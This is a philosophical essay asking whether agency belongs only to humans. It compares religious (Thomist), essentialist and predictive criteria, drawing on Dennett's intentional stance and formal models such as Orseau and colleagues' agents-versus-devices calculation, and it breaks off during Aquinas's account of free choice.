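# Should agency be attributed only to humans? Religious, essentialist and predictive criteria

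## What is claimed when something is called an agent

An agent is something that acts, and agency is the capacity to act. A woman who walks down a flight of stairs is acting. If she trips and tumbles down them, something is happening to her, though she reaches the bottom either way. Most people easily draw this distinction for humans, but they agree much less about whether apes, insects, bacteria, companies or computer programs can act. Some hold that only humans can, because of what their religion teaches about the soul or because they expect science to find a basic difference between humans and everything else. Others hold that a system is an agent if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as one, whatever it consists of.

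When an opponent attacks a chess program's queen, the program moves the queen to safety. A club player says the program wants to protect its queen. She expects it to do the same next time, and she is nearly always right. A theologian takes her remark as a figure of speech, because he believes that wanting requires an intellect and a will, which God gave to nothing on Earth except human beings. A biologist also rejects the remark, on the grounds that the program has nothing at stake. It does not feed or repair itself, and losing a queen leaves it unchanged. She would sooner call a bacterium an agent, because a bacterium dies if it fails to find food.

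The three of them agree about every move, and they could read the code together and agree about every line. So we should work out what each of them is claiming before we ask who is right.

### The senses of the word

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, "agent" first appears in English in an alchemical treatise of 1471, where it means a force capable of acting on matter. In that sense, acids and rivers are agents, and there is agency wherever one thing changes another. People who say that only humans are agents are using the word in a narrower sense, since they accept that rivers erode their banks.

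Philosophers usually mean something narrower, which goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) identified intentional actions as those about which one can ask "Why?" in the sense that calls for a reason. If a man is asked why he is working a pump handle, he may answer that he is filling the tank of the house. If he is asked why he knocked a cup off the table, he may answer that something startled him, which is a cause but not a reason. If he answers that he did not know he was doing it, the question does not apply. Anscombe admitted that the relevant sense of "Why?" is hard to define without circularity. Lilian O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls the approach strikingly social, which is apt because it identifies intentional actions by a question that one person can put to another.

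Davidson held that the reason for an action is a pair of mental states, a desire for some goal and a belief about how to reach it, and he argued that this pair causes the action. The entry on *Agency* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates this causal theory from the conception of agency that Anscombe and Davidson shared, on which a being has agency if and only if it can act intentionally. One can accept the conception and reject the causal theory. The conception also covers things people do unintentionally. If you turn on a light and so alert a burglar you didn't know was there, alerting him is still your action, because you turned on the light intentionally and, on Anscombe's and Davidson's view, turning on the light and alerting the burglar are the same event described in two ways.

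The two founders of this standard account disagreed about whether it confines agency to humans. Davidson thought that having the necessary beliefs and desires requires language, so only humans have them. Anscombe allowed that "brutes" can have intentions even though they lack any means of expressing them. In a passage quoted in *See, Its Eye is Fixed on It* (2020), she says that the movements of a cat stalking a bird do not express an intention, but that this is no reason to deny that the cat has one. Inferring "only humans are agents" from "agents act for reasons" therefore requires a further premise about the minds of animals.

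In 2009, Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues proposed a less demanding standard, which they called minimal agency. As Longin (2020) explains in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, a minimal agent distinguishes itself from its surroundings without needing an observer to draw the boundary, initiates changes in its interactions with those surroundings, and regulates those interactions by its own norms, which it can meet or fail to meet. It does not need beliefs or desires. A bacterium qualifies because it has the goal of continuing to exist.

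Scholars disagree about whether a chess program is an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues tie agency to metabolism, the process by which a living thing maintains itself, and conclude that artificial systems are not agents. Longin thinks that AI systems easily qualify because each pursues a goal that its programmers set. That conclusion seems hasty. His own condition requires a system to generate its norms itself, and a goal that a programmer wrote does not obviously meet it.

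An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes involuntary behaviour, purposeful activity such as a spider's, intentional action, and the autonomous action of self-conscious human beings. Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, would give up looking for a single threshold. They think philosophers are too ready to dismiss talk of artefacts acting as a conceptual confusion, and technologists are too ready to deny any difference between what a person does and what a program does. In their view, agency comes in degrees and along several dimensions. If so, anyone who wants to reserve agency for humans has to specify what degree and kind they mean.

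Moral agency requires more than any of this. It is the capacity to act in ways for which one can be held morally responsible. A two-year-old who throws a cup acts on purpose, but it would be unreasonable to blame her as one would blame an adult. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, also distinguishes moral agency from legal agency, the ability to create, alter or extinguish rights and duties through one's actions. A corporation can make contracts and be sued in its own name, whether or not it is a moral agent. Fourie classes the moral agency of individual non-humans as controversial and doubts that any AI system has it. A system could lack moral agency and still be an agent in one of the other senses.

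### Consciousness, personhood and moral concern

People often take the word "agent" to imply more than it means, most commonly consciousness, or having experiences. Some theorists do make consciousness a condition of agency. Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti, in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, cite the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi as requiring at least a minimal degree of it, but they define an agent simply as a system that models its surroundings and uses the model when it next interacts with them. Agency may require consciousness, but that would be a substantial theory about agency, and someone who denies that a machine feels anything has not yet denied that it acts. Consciousness also doesn't guarantee much agency, since a patient who wakes up paralysed during an operation feels a great deal but can do almost nothing.

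Personhood is also distinct from agency. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that persons differ from other agents in the structure of their will, because they care about which of their desires move them. A smoker, for example, may want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting it. On this view, some agents are not persons. In law, some persons are not agents, since, as Fourie notes, newborn children are legal persons although they cannot make a contract.

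A being can have a claim on our moral concern before it can do much, as the newborn does. Likewise, denying that a dog is an agent does not make it acceptable to kick it. Symons and Abumusab make the corresponding point about machines, that we can study what an artefact does as an agent without assuming that it has the moral standing of an adult human. Calling the chess program an agent does not mean that we owe it anything.

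### What agency is, how to detect it, how to treat it

A criterion for agency can answer any one of three questions and leave the other two open: what agency consists in, how we can tell that something has it, and how we ought to treat whatever has it.

Litmus paper turns red in acid. This reaction is a good way to detect an acid, but it isn't part of what makes something an acid. Philosophers would call the litmus test an evidential criterion of acidity, and the chemist's account of what an acid is a constitutive criterion.

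Predictive success could either determine whether something is an agent or serve only as evidence that it is. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls it the "intentional stance" when we predict a system by assuming that it acts rationally on beliefs and desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that the success of such predictions settles whether it is appropriate to ascribe mental states and agency to the system. Most defenders of the causal theory are instead realists, who hold that such descriptions are appropriate only if the system has the right internal states, with the right content. A realist can still use predictive success as evidence of those states. Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff, for instance, hold that we are justified in ascribing mental states to animals when doing so best explains their behaviour, which is a rule about evidence and leaves open what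 those states are.

If having a rational soul is what makes a being an agent, then the soul is a constitutive criterion for agency, but we have no obvious way to test whether a being has one. Legal rules often settle how to treat something without settling what it is. Fourie reports an observation by the business ethicist Manuel Velasquez that people can declare that they will deal with a corporation as if it had intentions. Courts then know how to treat the corporation, but the declaration leaves open whether it literally intends anything.

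The chess player and the theologian may therefore not be contradicting each other. She finds that she predicts the program's moves best by assuming it wants to protect its queen. He replies that the program has no soul. If her remark was about evidence, or about a convenient way of talking, he can accept all of it. They disagree once she adds that being an agent is nothing more than being best predicted in this way.

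### The claim that only humans are agents

The humans-only thesis is the claim that, among physical beings, only humans are agents. The restriction to physical beings sets God and angels aside. The thesis allows that some humans are not agents, so its defenders can grant that a man in a deep coma does nothing. It also implies that a chimpanzee cracking a nut with a stone is not acting, even in some lesser way. The claim that only humans are moral agents, or that only humans are persons, is weaker, and someone can accept it while rejecting the thesis.

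Two arguments support the thesis. The religious one runs as follows:

1. A physical being is an agent only if it has a rational soul, an immaterial principle of intellect and free choice.
2. Among physical beings, only humans have rational souls.
3. Therefore, among physical beings, only humans are agents.

The argument from expected science has a similar shape:

1. Science will find a basic difference between human beings and all other physical things.
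2. Only what is on the human side of that difference can be an agent.
3. Therefore, among physical beings, only humans are agents.

Both arguments are valid, meaning that nobody can consistently accept the premises and deny the conclusion. But each premise needs its own support. A believer might agree that only humans have rational souls and still think that a dog fetching a stick is acting. A geneticist might expect to find some stretch of DNA that all humans and no other creatures have, but see no reason to think it is relevant to the capacity to act. People who rely on the argument from science usually mean something deeper than a single gene. They suppose that humanity is a natural kind, a category like gold whose members share a nature that science discovers. Even so, their first premise is a prediction, and their conclusion can be no more certain than that prediction.

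The rival view rests on the predictive criterion, by which a system counts as an agent if and only if describing it as one predicts its behaviour better than other descriptions do. Any other ground for granting or denying agency, such as a soul, a kind of body or an inner mechanism, is a non-predictive criterion.

A non-predictive criterion for agency need not exclude non-humans. The biologist looks for self-maintenance, regardless of how well anybody predicts the chess program, and she finds it in bacteria. Barzegar and colleagues look for a capacity to model the environment. They explicitly make their definition neutral about what sort of thing has this capacity, and they suggest that even four electrons, suitably organised, might have it. Longin describes a stricter Davidsonian test, under which a system's representations must arise from the system itself rather than from its designers.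 He thinks that current AI systems fail this test, but it does not require being human, and a future machine could in principle pass.

So an argument against the humans-only thesis does not establish the predictive criterion, on which prediction is all there is to agency, or vice versa.

### When the dispute is only about a word

Because "agent" has so many senses, some disputes about agency are bound to be merely about the word. In *Verbal Disputes*, David Chalmers offers a way to identify such disputes. He starts with an example from William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps to the far side, always facing him. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "going round" means. He does if it means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then to one side, then behind. Once the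 people arguing distinguish these two meanings, they have nothing left to disagree about.

Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about what some expression means. His test is to bar the parties from using the expression. If they can still state a non-verbal disagreement that was part of the original dispute, the dispute was not wholly verbal. For questions of the form "What is X?" he recommends replacing the contested word with numbered versions, one for each party's definition.

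Suppose a theologian and a biologist disagree about whether a bacterium is an agent. They can replace the word with two terms: an agent-1 acts for reasons, and an agent-2 keeps itself in existence by regulating its exchanges with its surroundings. Both will probably say that the bacterium is an agent-2 but not an agent-1. If no disagreement about bacteria remains, their dispute was only about the meaning of "agent".

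Chalmers adds that whether a dispute is verbal depends on the people having it, so another pair might have a substantial disagreement over the same sentence about bacteria. Many disputes are partly verbal and partly not. He thinks verbal confusions trouble the literature on several philosophical questions, including "What is action?", though he allows that each of these debates has real content too. He also notes that some words have consequences of their own. What counts as "murder" may be a question of usage, but a defendant has good reason to care about the answer, and the same could be true of "agent" in a court that had to assign liability.

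The test can also fail when a word expresses a concept so basic that no other words can express it, because banning the word then leaves people unable to state a real disagreement. Agency may be such a concept. Some philosophers hold that an agent's power to start something is irreducible, and they might object that any substitute for "acts" changes the subject.

Even without the words "agent" and "wants", however, the player and the theologian could still ask whether any fact about the program, beyond its moves and the descriptions that best predict them, settles whether it has a goal. If the player thinks there is no such fact and the theologian thinks there is, they disagree about the program. The biologist would agree with the theologian that there is such a fact, but not about which fact it is.

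## The view that agents are whatever is best predicted as agents

The chess player's position is close to Daniel Dennett's view that predictive success settles whether something is an agent. Dennett wrote more about belief than about agency, but if agents are things that act on beliefs and desires, a test for beliefs and desires is also a test for agency.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

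Suppose you are playing chess against a computer and want to know its next move. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, distinguishes three ways to predict it. From the physical stance, you would use the laws of nature to trace how your move affects the machine's circuits until they produce a reply. This would work in principle, but there are far too many variables for anyone to do it. From the design stance, you would follow the program's instructions yourself, if you knew them, and get the same answer as the computer, provided that nothing breaks. From the intentional stance, you would ignore both circuits and program, work out the best move given the rules, the position and the goal of checkmate, and expect the computer to play it.

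Each step away from physics makes prediction easier and riskier. If the machine malfunctions, design-stance and intentional-stance predictions both fail, and intentional-stance predictions also fail if the program plays badly. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, points out that almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but that predicting what it will do when full of liquid helium requires physics.

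Dennett thought that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so a human opponent could only treat them as rational players. The same person can take the intentional stance to play against the computer, the design stance to improve its program and the physical stance to repair the hardware.

An intentional prediction has four steps. You first decide to treat the thing as a rational agent. You then work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and after that what it ought to want. Finally, you predict that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs. Dennett suggests assuming that the system believes all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. A false belief needs a special explanation, such as an illusion or a lie. He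 starts with basic desires, such as those for survival, food and the absence of pain, and adds desires for whatever the system believes is a means to them.

For example, a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another. We assume that it knows where both are and that it wants to eat and avoid danger, so we expect it to go for the cheese. We can predict this without knowing anything about its brain or training. Dennett observes that when such a prediction fails, we first revise our view of what the creature knows or how much it wants things, and only later question its rationality.

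The method often leaves several possibilities open. In a typical chess position, perhaps half a dozen of the legal moves have any merit, and we may be unable to tell which of those the opponent will choose, but ruling out the others still helps a great deal.

### From a useful method to a criterion

In 1971, Dennett defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour we can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He added that this definition does not imply that the system really has them. We would predict the same moves from a chess computer whether we called its information "beliefs" or "belief-analogues".

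In 1981 Dennett made the stronger claim that any system the method predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". This makes predictive success a constitutive criterion, in the terms introduced above. Dennett said that he had argued for this position before, though he admitted that he had sometimes made belief sound more relative to the observer than he intended.

One worry is that this view makes everything a believer. Dennett imagines that the lectern in his lecture room believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational lectern would then stay put, as this one does. He answers that these attributions give us no new predictive power, because we already knew that the lectern would stand still and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. We do not know the chess computer's next move in advance, however, and assuming that it is trying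 to win helps us to predict it.

Dennett is more willing to treat lightning as an agent. An electrician once told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a second-best path, so you can protect a water pump by giving the lightning a better and more obvious route. Dennett concedes that some attributions of this kind are metaphors or worse. But he thinks it would be an endless task to sort the things that really have beliefs from those we merely find it useful to treat as if they did, and he prefers to start from the fact that treating them this way helps predict all of them, at least a little.

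Another worry is that predicting something as an agent is useful only because of our ignorance. An engineer who fully understands a thermostat doesn't need to say that it wants the room to be warmer. Robert Nozick suggested imagining Martians who find us as simple as engineers find thermostats. They can predict everything that happens on Wall Street by tracking particles, without ever thinking of brokers as wanting anything. This raises the question of whether we would still count as believers from their point of view.

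Dennett replies that these Martians would be missing something objective. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can predict the exact movements of his fingers and vocal cords. But he could have placed the same order with indefinitely many other movements, and the effect on the market would have been the same. Martians who don't see that all these movements would be orders for 500 shares miss a real regularity, even though all their predictions come true. On Dennett's view, we choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it would succeed is an objective fact.

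The Martian example also shows that "best predicted" cannot just mean "most accurately predicted". The Martians can predict the broker's behaviour more accurately from physics than anyone could from the broker's beliefs, so on that reading nobody would be an agent. A defender of the predictive criterion has to consider how much effort a prediction takes as well as how accurate it is.

### Why Dennett thinks the patterns are real

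*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) proposes measuring a description by the number of bits it takes. The paper shows several pictures, each made of 900 black or white dots that form five black bars with some random specks. You could send someone an exact copy by listing every dot, which takes 900 bits. Or you could send a rule ("ten black, then ten white, and so on") followed by a list of exceptions. Naming one dot out of 900 takes ten bits, so nine exceptions take about ninety bits, and the rule adds only a few more. One picture has so much noise that using the rule saves no bits.

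Dennett says that a pattern exists in data if some description of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". So a pattern can exist without anyone noticing it, and creatures with different senses or interests might see patterns that we miss.

The same data can contain more than one pattern. Dennett imagines two people betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple rule and accepts that he will often be wrong, while Brown uses a complicated rule that also predicts some of what Jones treats as noise. Brown is right more often, but Jones does less work and can place more bets. If both make money, Dennett sees no reason to call either pattern an illusion. Similarly, he thinks two interpretations of a person might attribute somewhat different beliefs to her but predict her behavior about equally well, and that there might then be no fact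 about which is correct.

Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point, not a physical part of an object. So is the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock Dennett has ever lost, but only the centre of gravity is useful to science. Dennett thinks we should count centres of gravity as real in this sense, and that beliefs are real in the same sense. He calls his position "mild realism". It is milder than the realism of Jerry Fodor, who held that beliefs are real only if the pattern in behaviour matches a pattern of structures in the brain. Dennett thinks behaviour can be orderly without such a match, just as a bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics although nothing in the bird represents them.

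His most elaborate example is the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, which is played on a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on, and every other cell is off. This rule is the grid's entire physics, so anyone who applies it can predict the grid's future perfectly. Yet one could in principle build a computer out of these cells and program it to play chess. A self-reproducing machine that includes such a computer would, by one estimate, take ten trillion cells and need a screen three kilometres wide.

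You could predict this machine by calculating the state of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks. If you knew which configurations stood for which moves, you could instead ask what White's best move was. The second method can fail, because the program may play badly or stray cells may damage the machine, but it takes far less calculation. Nothing in the Game of Life is hidden, so we know that the chess player contains only cells following the rule, and that no extra ingredient explains why the second method works.

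### Why species and material do not matter

This account does not depend on what kind of thing the system is. Dennett says that we treat a chess computer as an intentional system regardless of its material, origin, consciousness or moral standing. He imagines a distant planet whose inhabitants move about, multiply and react to events, but may otherwise be nothing like us. If natural selection produced them, they will mostly respond to common events in ways that help them survive and reproduce. So we can work out what would harm or benefit them, ascribe suitable beliefs and desires, and predict what they will do. We need not assume that they eat, sleep or enjoy anything we enjoy.

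Dennett says that the method works on mammals, birds, fish, insects, spiders and even clams. For example, we can use it to predict that a clam that believes there is danger will keep its shell closed until something convinces it that the danger has passed. He also applies the method to plants, recommending that people who live where spring storms come late plant apple trees that are cautious about concluding that it is spring. If predictive success is what makes something an agent, the humans-only thesis is false, because many things besides humans and apes are agents.

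Being human isn't sufficient for agency either. In extreme cases, a person may become so unpredictable from the intentional stance that those around him give it up and rely on the patterns they have learned in his responses.

A system's structure still limits what it can do. We might call one state of a simple thermostat the belief that the room is too cold, but the same device could be connected to regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so there is little reason to say that the state is about heat. Dennett then imagines giving the thermostat an eye that can recognise shivering people, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each addition, it becomes harder to use the device for anything but heating a room, and more natural to say that it has beliefs about heat.

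The improved thermostat would need a far more complicated interior. Dennett therefore accepts that versatile behaviour severely limits what can be inside a believer. But these are limits on what could produce the behaviour, and he does not add them as a separate test for being a believer. He also finds no point between the simplest thermostat and a human being at which genuine representation of the world begins.

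### Agents and devices

Dennett compared the stances informally. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turned the comparison into a calculation. The paper begins with three examples adapted from Dennett. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, which Newtonian physics predicts directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if the temperature is too low" and "keep the temperature near the target" are about equally simple. The third example is a neural network from the Go program AlphaGo, which plays well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" is short.

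On this view, a system is an agent if describing it as one predicts its behavior better than other kinds of description do. A system can therefore be an agent without planning anything, as with the network, which only reacts to the position on the board.

Orseau and colleagues consider any system that receives an input and produces an output at each time step. They describe it either as a device, which is a rule that gives the next output from what has happened so far, or as an agent, which has a goal and tends to choose the output that best serves it. Because there are many possible devices and goals, they combine all the devices into a "mixture", a weighted average of the probabilities that each device gives to the observed behaviour, and do the same for the agents.

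Let D be the probability that the device mixture gives to the observed behaviour, and A the probability that the agent mixture gives to it. Before seeing anything, Orseau and colleagues assign a probability of one half to each kind of description. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the system is an agent:

P(agent | behaviour) = ½A / (½A + ½D) = A / (A + D)

They tested this in a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons, where a yellow triangle can move up, down, left or right. A device responds only to the kind of cell in front of it and to its own last move. With six kinds of cell and four possible last moves, there are 24 situations, and so 4²⁴ possible tables of responses, or about 280 trillion. The device mixture learns from the triangle's moves. The first time the triangle is in a given situation, each move has a probability of 1/4. If it goes left, the probability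 of left in that situation rises to 2/5, and if it goes left there again, to 3/6.

An agent's goal is to reach a particular one of four balloons. Orseau and colleagues work out the best moves towards each balloon from every position. They assume that an agent makes one of the best moves most of the time and otherwise slips. Since they do not know how often it slips, they average over all possible rates.

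In one trial, the triangle goes straight to the magenta balloon. Orseau and colleagues report the negative natural logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better prediction. The device mixture scores 18.16, so it gave this path a probability of about one in 77 million. The agent mixture scores 11.31, or about one in 82,000. Both probabilities are small because the triangle could have taken so many paths, and only the ratio between the probabilities matters. The scores differ by 6.85, and e^6.85 is about 944. If the triangle was at first equally likely to be an agent or a device, the odds that it is an agent are now 944 to 1, a probability of about 0.999. Any other starting odds would also be multiplied by 944.

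The table gives the scores that Orseau and colleagues report for five paths, with the odds that follow from them.

| Path | Device score | Agent score | Odds, starting from equal priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a circle for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Over 200 million to 1 for device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | About 944 to 1 for agent |
| To the blue balloon by a long detour | 83.53 | 72.04 | About 98,000 to 1 for agent |
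| Towards one balloon, then another (goal fixed) | 64.49 | 92.14 | About a trillion to 1 for device |
| The same path (goal may change) | 64.49 | 30.30 | About 700 trillion to 1 for agent |
| 100 random steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | About 12 to 1 for device |

The circling triangle always does the same thing in the same situation, so the device mixture soon predicts it well. The agent mixture does worse than giving each of the four moves an equal chance at every step, which would score 34.66. On the detour, the triangle takes 66 steps to reach a balloon it could have reached in 36, but it still counts as an agent. The balloon is hard to reach, and assuming the triangle was heading there, however clumsily, predicts its moves better than any table of reactions does.

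In another trial, the triangle heads for one balloon, then turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. If the agent mixture assumes that an agent never changes its goal, about half of this journey looks like mistakes, and the device description is favoured by a trillion to one. Orseau and colleagues then allow the goal to change, with a probability that falls as the path gets longer. Under this revised assumption about agents, the same moves favour the agent description by about 700 trillion to one.

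For the random path, the formula gives a probability of 0.92 that the triangle is a device. But giving each move an equal chance would score 138.63, which is better than either mixture, so neither description captures a pattern. The formula still favours one of them because it allows only two options, agent or device. Dennett's test for real patterns would instead show that there is nothing in the path to describe efficiently.

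### What the grid cannot show

These results depend heavily on which four goals were included. Circling counts as device-like partly because no balloon rewards it. If the list had included going round in circles as a goal, the agent mixture would have predicted the circle much better. The triangle also follows walls in one trial, and Orseau and colleagues admit that one may be tempted to say it wants to avoid them. They prefer the description "when there is a wall in front, turn right", but their calculation did not include avoiding walls as a possible goal.

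The agents in the grid also know exactly where everything is. Dennett's method attributes beliefs, and much of its usefulness comes from explaining what people do when their beliefs are false. A man who walks to a shop that closed an hour ago is acting sensibly on a false belief. In the grid, a triangle that took the long way round because it did not know about a gap in the wall would instead seem to slip many times. The general theory allows agents that are uncertain about their surroundings and learn about them, but the experiments do not include any.

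The devices also cannot detect anything beyond the next cell or store more than one move, and a device that could might also go straight to the magenta balloon. In the most general version of the theory, the devices include every possible computer program, with more weight on shorter ones. Some of these programs calculate the best way to reach a goal. Describing an agent as a device then adds at most the length of a program that turns goals into behaviour, so the advantage of the agent description stays limited however long we watch.

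Orseau and colleagues suggest avoiding this by giving less weight to programs that take a long time to run. But their theory doesn't count the time agents spend planning, so everything might then look like an agent, and they propose giving agents less weight to compensate. None of these choices seems unreasonable to me, but we can't tell which to make by watching the triangle.

Orseau and colleagues accept this consequence. They describe the result as a subjective probability that depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases, and they leave others to test how well it matches human judgements.

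What moves the triangle also makes no difference to the calculation. If the experimenter dictates every step of a path that leads straight to a balloon, the result is the same as for a robot that planned the route. Someone who accepts the predictive criterion will see no problem with this, but a realist about mental states will say that the experimenter was the only agent.

### Later attempts to formalise and measure agency

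McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, remove the restriction to a short list of goals and a known environment. They imagine a theorist who knows how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs and looks for beliefs and a goal that would together make those responses optimal. The beliefs may be about a world quite unlike the system's own.

They prove that every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial. They also prove that for any deterministic system, one whose responses involve no chance, some combination of beliefs and a goal makes its actual behaviour the only optimal behaviour. The proof extends Dennett's lectern example to all deterministic systems by using a belief that anyone could attribute to anything, that the system must act exactly as it does or lose all hope of success.

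McGregor and colleagues describe the result as "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'", and say that it poses a challenge for Orseau and colleagues' approach. If every deterministic behaviour is optimal for some combination of beliefs and goal, we cannot recognise agents by some special way of behaving. Orseau and colleagues can still get a definite answer, but only by limiting the goals or giving some more weight than others.

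The two approaches also differ on whether the descriptions compete. Bayes' rule treats "agent" and "device" as rival hypotheses, so one gains probability as the other loses it. McGregor and colleagues insist that the mechanical and goal-based descriptions both explain the same behaviour and do not compete. This seems closer to Dennett, who was willing to take all three stances towards one computer. If the two descriptions do not compete, "944 to 1" measures how much better one predicts the triangle's path than the other, not the odds on a hidden fact about the triangle.

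They also show how the attributed beliefs can change over time. If an interpretation fits a system now, an updated version of it will fit after the next input and output. The update follows Bayes' rule, but we must also treat the system as if it had learned that it has not yet succeeded. In their model, the system's goal is to succeed at least once. If it has already succeeded, nothing it does now matters, so it should act on the assumption that it has not. This does not hold for every system with limited memory.

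McGregor and colleagues acknowledge they have no way yet to say which interpretations are better or more natural than others, so they cannot capture Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is far more productive for some systems than for others. They suspect the answer involves the limits on what real systems can compute. Millhouse (2021) had already proposed a test that might help, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a given pattern. He argues that when the pattern is really there, a short computer program can do the interpreting. The test would therefore count against any interpretation that has to list the system's behaviour case by case. Millhouse says his test supports a stronger realism than Dennett's.

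Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, study agency in AI systems using a different quantity, empowerment, which is roughly how much control a system has over what it will observe next. They calculate it for a simulated agent in a T-shaped maze, with cheese in one arm and an electric shock in the other. The agent can go left, go right or visit a cue that reveals where the cheese is. Once it enters an arm, it cannot leave.

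At the start, left and right both offer an even chance of cheese or shock, so the agent has only two distinguishable options, and its empowerment is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. If it enters an arm, every later action has the same result and its empowerment falls to 0. If it visits the cue first, its three actions lead to three different observations, and its empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. Wilson and colleagues describe 0, 1 and 1.585 bits as low, intermediate and high degrees of agency.

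Empowerment probably does not measure whether something is an agent. The agent in the maze runs the same program throughout, and only its situation and its knowledge of that situation change. A woman locked in a cell has less control over what happens next than she had when she was free, but she is no less an agent in the sense that concerns Dennett or the theologian. The measure also depends on how we classify observations. Wilson and colleagues report that in a standard software version of the same maze, which distinguishes 24 observations, empowerment is at its maximum before the agent moves.

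Their definition of agency also departs from the predictive criterion. It requires that an agent's actions follow rationally from its beliefs and desires, and that an observer can trace those actions to the internal states that caused them. This is easy in their simulated agent, whose beliefs and preferences are explicit parts of the model. A system could be highly predictable from the intentional stance and still fail the second requirement, if nothing inside it corresponded to the beliefs and desires we used to predict it.

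## The religious case for reserving agency to humans

Wilson and colleagues look inside a system for states that match the beliefs and desires we ascribe to it. The theologian watching the chess game would not find such states sufficient, because he believes an agent needs a rational soul and that, among physical beings, only humans have one.

Many believers accept this because their scripture or church teaches it. But some have also argued for it from premises they expected unbelievers to share. The most influential of these arguments comes from Thomas Aquinas, a thirteenth-century Dominican friar whose *Summa theologiae* still shapes Catholic thought about the soul.

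### Aquinas on the intellect

Aquinas does not mean anything ghostly by "soul". Aquinas, in *Of Man Who Is Composed Of A Spiritual And A Corporeal Substance*, a part of the *Summa*, defines a soul as the first principle of life in a living thing, so a dog has a soul too. He thinks a dog's soul does nothing apart from the dog's body and cannot exist without it. What he has to show is that the human soul is different. We can set out his reasoning, and what he builds on it, in seven steps:

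1. Human beings understand universals, such as what a stone is, and not only particular stones.
2. Whatever a bodily organ takes in, it takes in as a particular thing.
3. So we do not understand by means of a bodily organ.
4. Something that operates without a bodily organ can exist without a body, so the human soul is immaterial.
5. Nothing can make an immaterial soul out of matter, so God creates each one directly.
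6. A being that understands goodness in general is not bound to want any particular good, so it can choose freely.
7. A being that chooses freely is master of its own acts, and no other physical being is.

You see a stone as one grey thing of a certain shape, but when you understand what a stone is, you understand something true of every stone, including those nobody has seen. Aquinas holds that matter makes a thing this individual and not another. If the intellect were material, it would therefore receive the stone only as an individual, as the senses do, and we could never understand stones in general.

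He also argues that the intellect can know every kind of body, which it could not do if it had a bodily nature of its own, because that nature would interfere. Everything tastes bitter to a feverish man because his tongue is itself bitter, and liquid in a coloured glass vase seems to have the colour of the glass. This argument is weaker than the argument from universals, which does not depend on it. An organ's own nature need not distort what it registers, since a camera with metal parts takes good photographs of metal.

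A computer program, which is wholly material, can sort photographs of stones from photographs of bread, including stones it has never processed before. A Thomist will deny that the program grasps the universal, because sorting stones is different from understanding what a stone is. The philosopher James Ross sharpened this argument in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (1992). If a calculator gives the right sum for every pair of numbers anyone enters, its outputs also fit a second function, which matches addition on all those pairs but differs from it for some pair too large for the machine to handle. Ross argued that no physical fact about the calculator settles which of the two functions it computes. But a person who adds, he held, is really adding, not doing something that has merely agreed with addition so far, so her thinking is definite in a way that no physical process is.

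One could reply that human thinking may be no more definite than the calculator's. Ross thought this self-defeating, since anyone who believed it would have to admit that he had never reasoned validly, even in reaching that belief. He may be right about that, but his claim that nothing physical could settle which function a system computes is more doubtful. Many philosophers think that the system's history, or the job someone built it to do, could settle it.

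Aquinas's account also allows for the fact that a blow to the head can stop a person from thinking. He held that the intellect depends on the body for the images it works on, as sight depends on colours, and he explained in the same way why thinking can tire the body. Brain injuries therefore do not refute him, although they would be less surprising if the brain did the thinking.

On this view, God must create each rational soul directly because the soul has no matter. Parents can pass on flesh, but they have nothing from which to make a rational soul. The Catholic Church still teaches that God creates each soul directly. Alan Turing pointed out to theologians in 1950 that this argument does not show that God could give such a soul only to a human body.

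### Free choice and mastery

*Of Free-will*, another part of the *Summa*, compares a stone, a sheep and a man. The stone falls without judging anything. The sheep sees a wolf and judges that it should run, but by instinct, not reasoning. A man who sees the wolf can compare courses of action, such as running or staying to protect a child. Aquinas thinks that in such practical matters reason can support either choice, and so the man is free.

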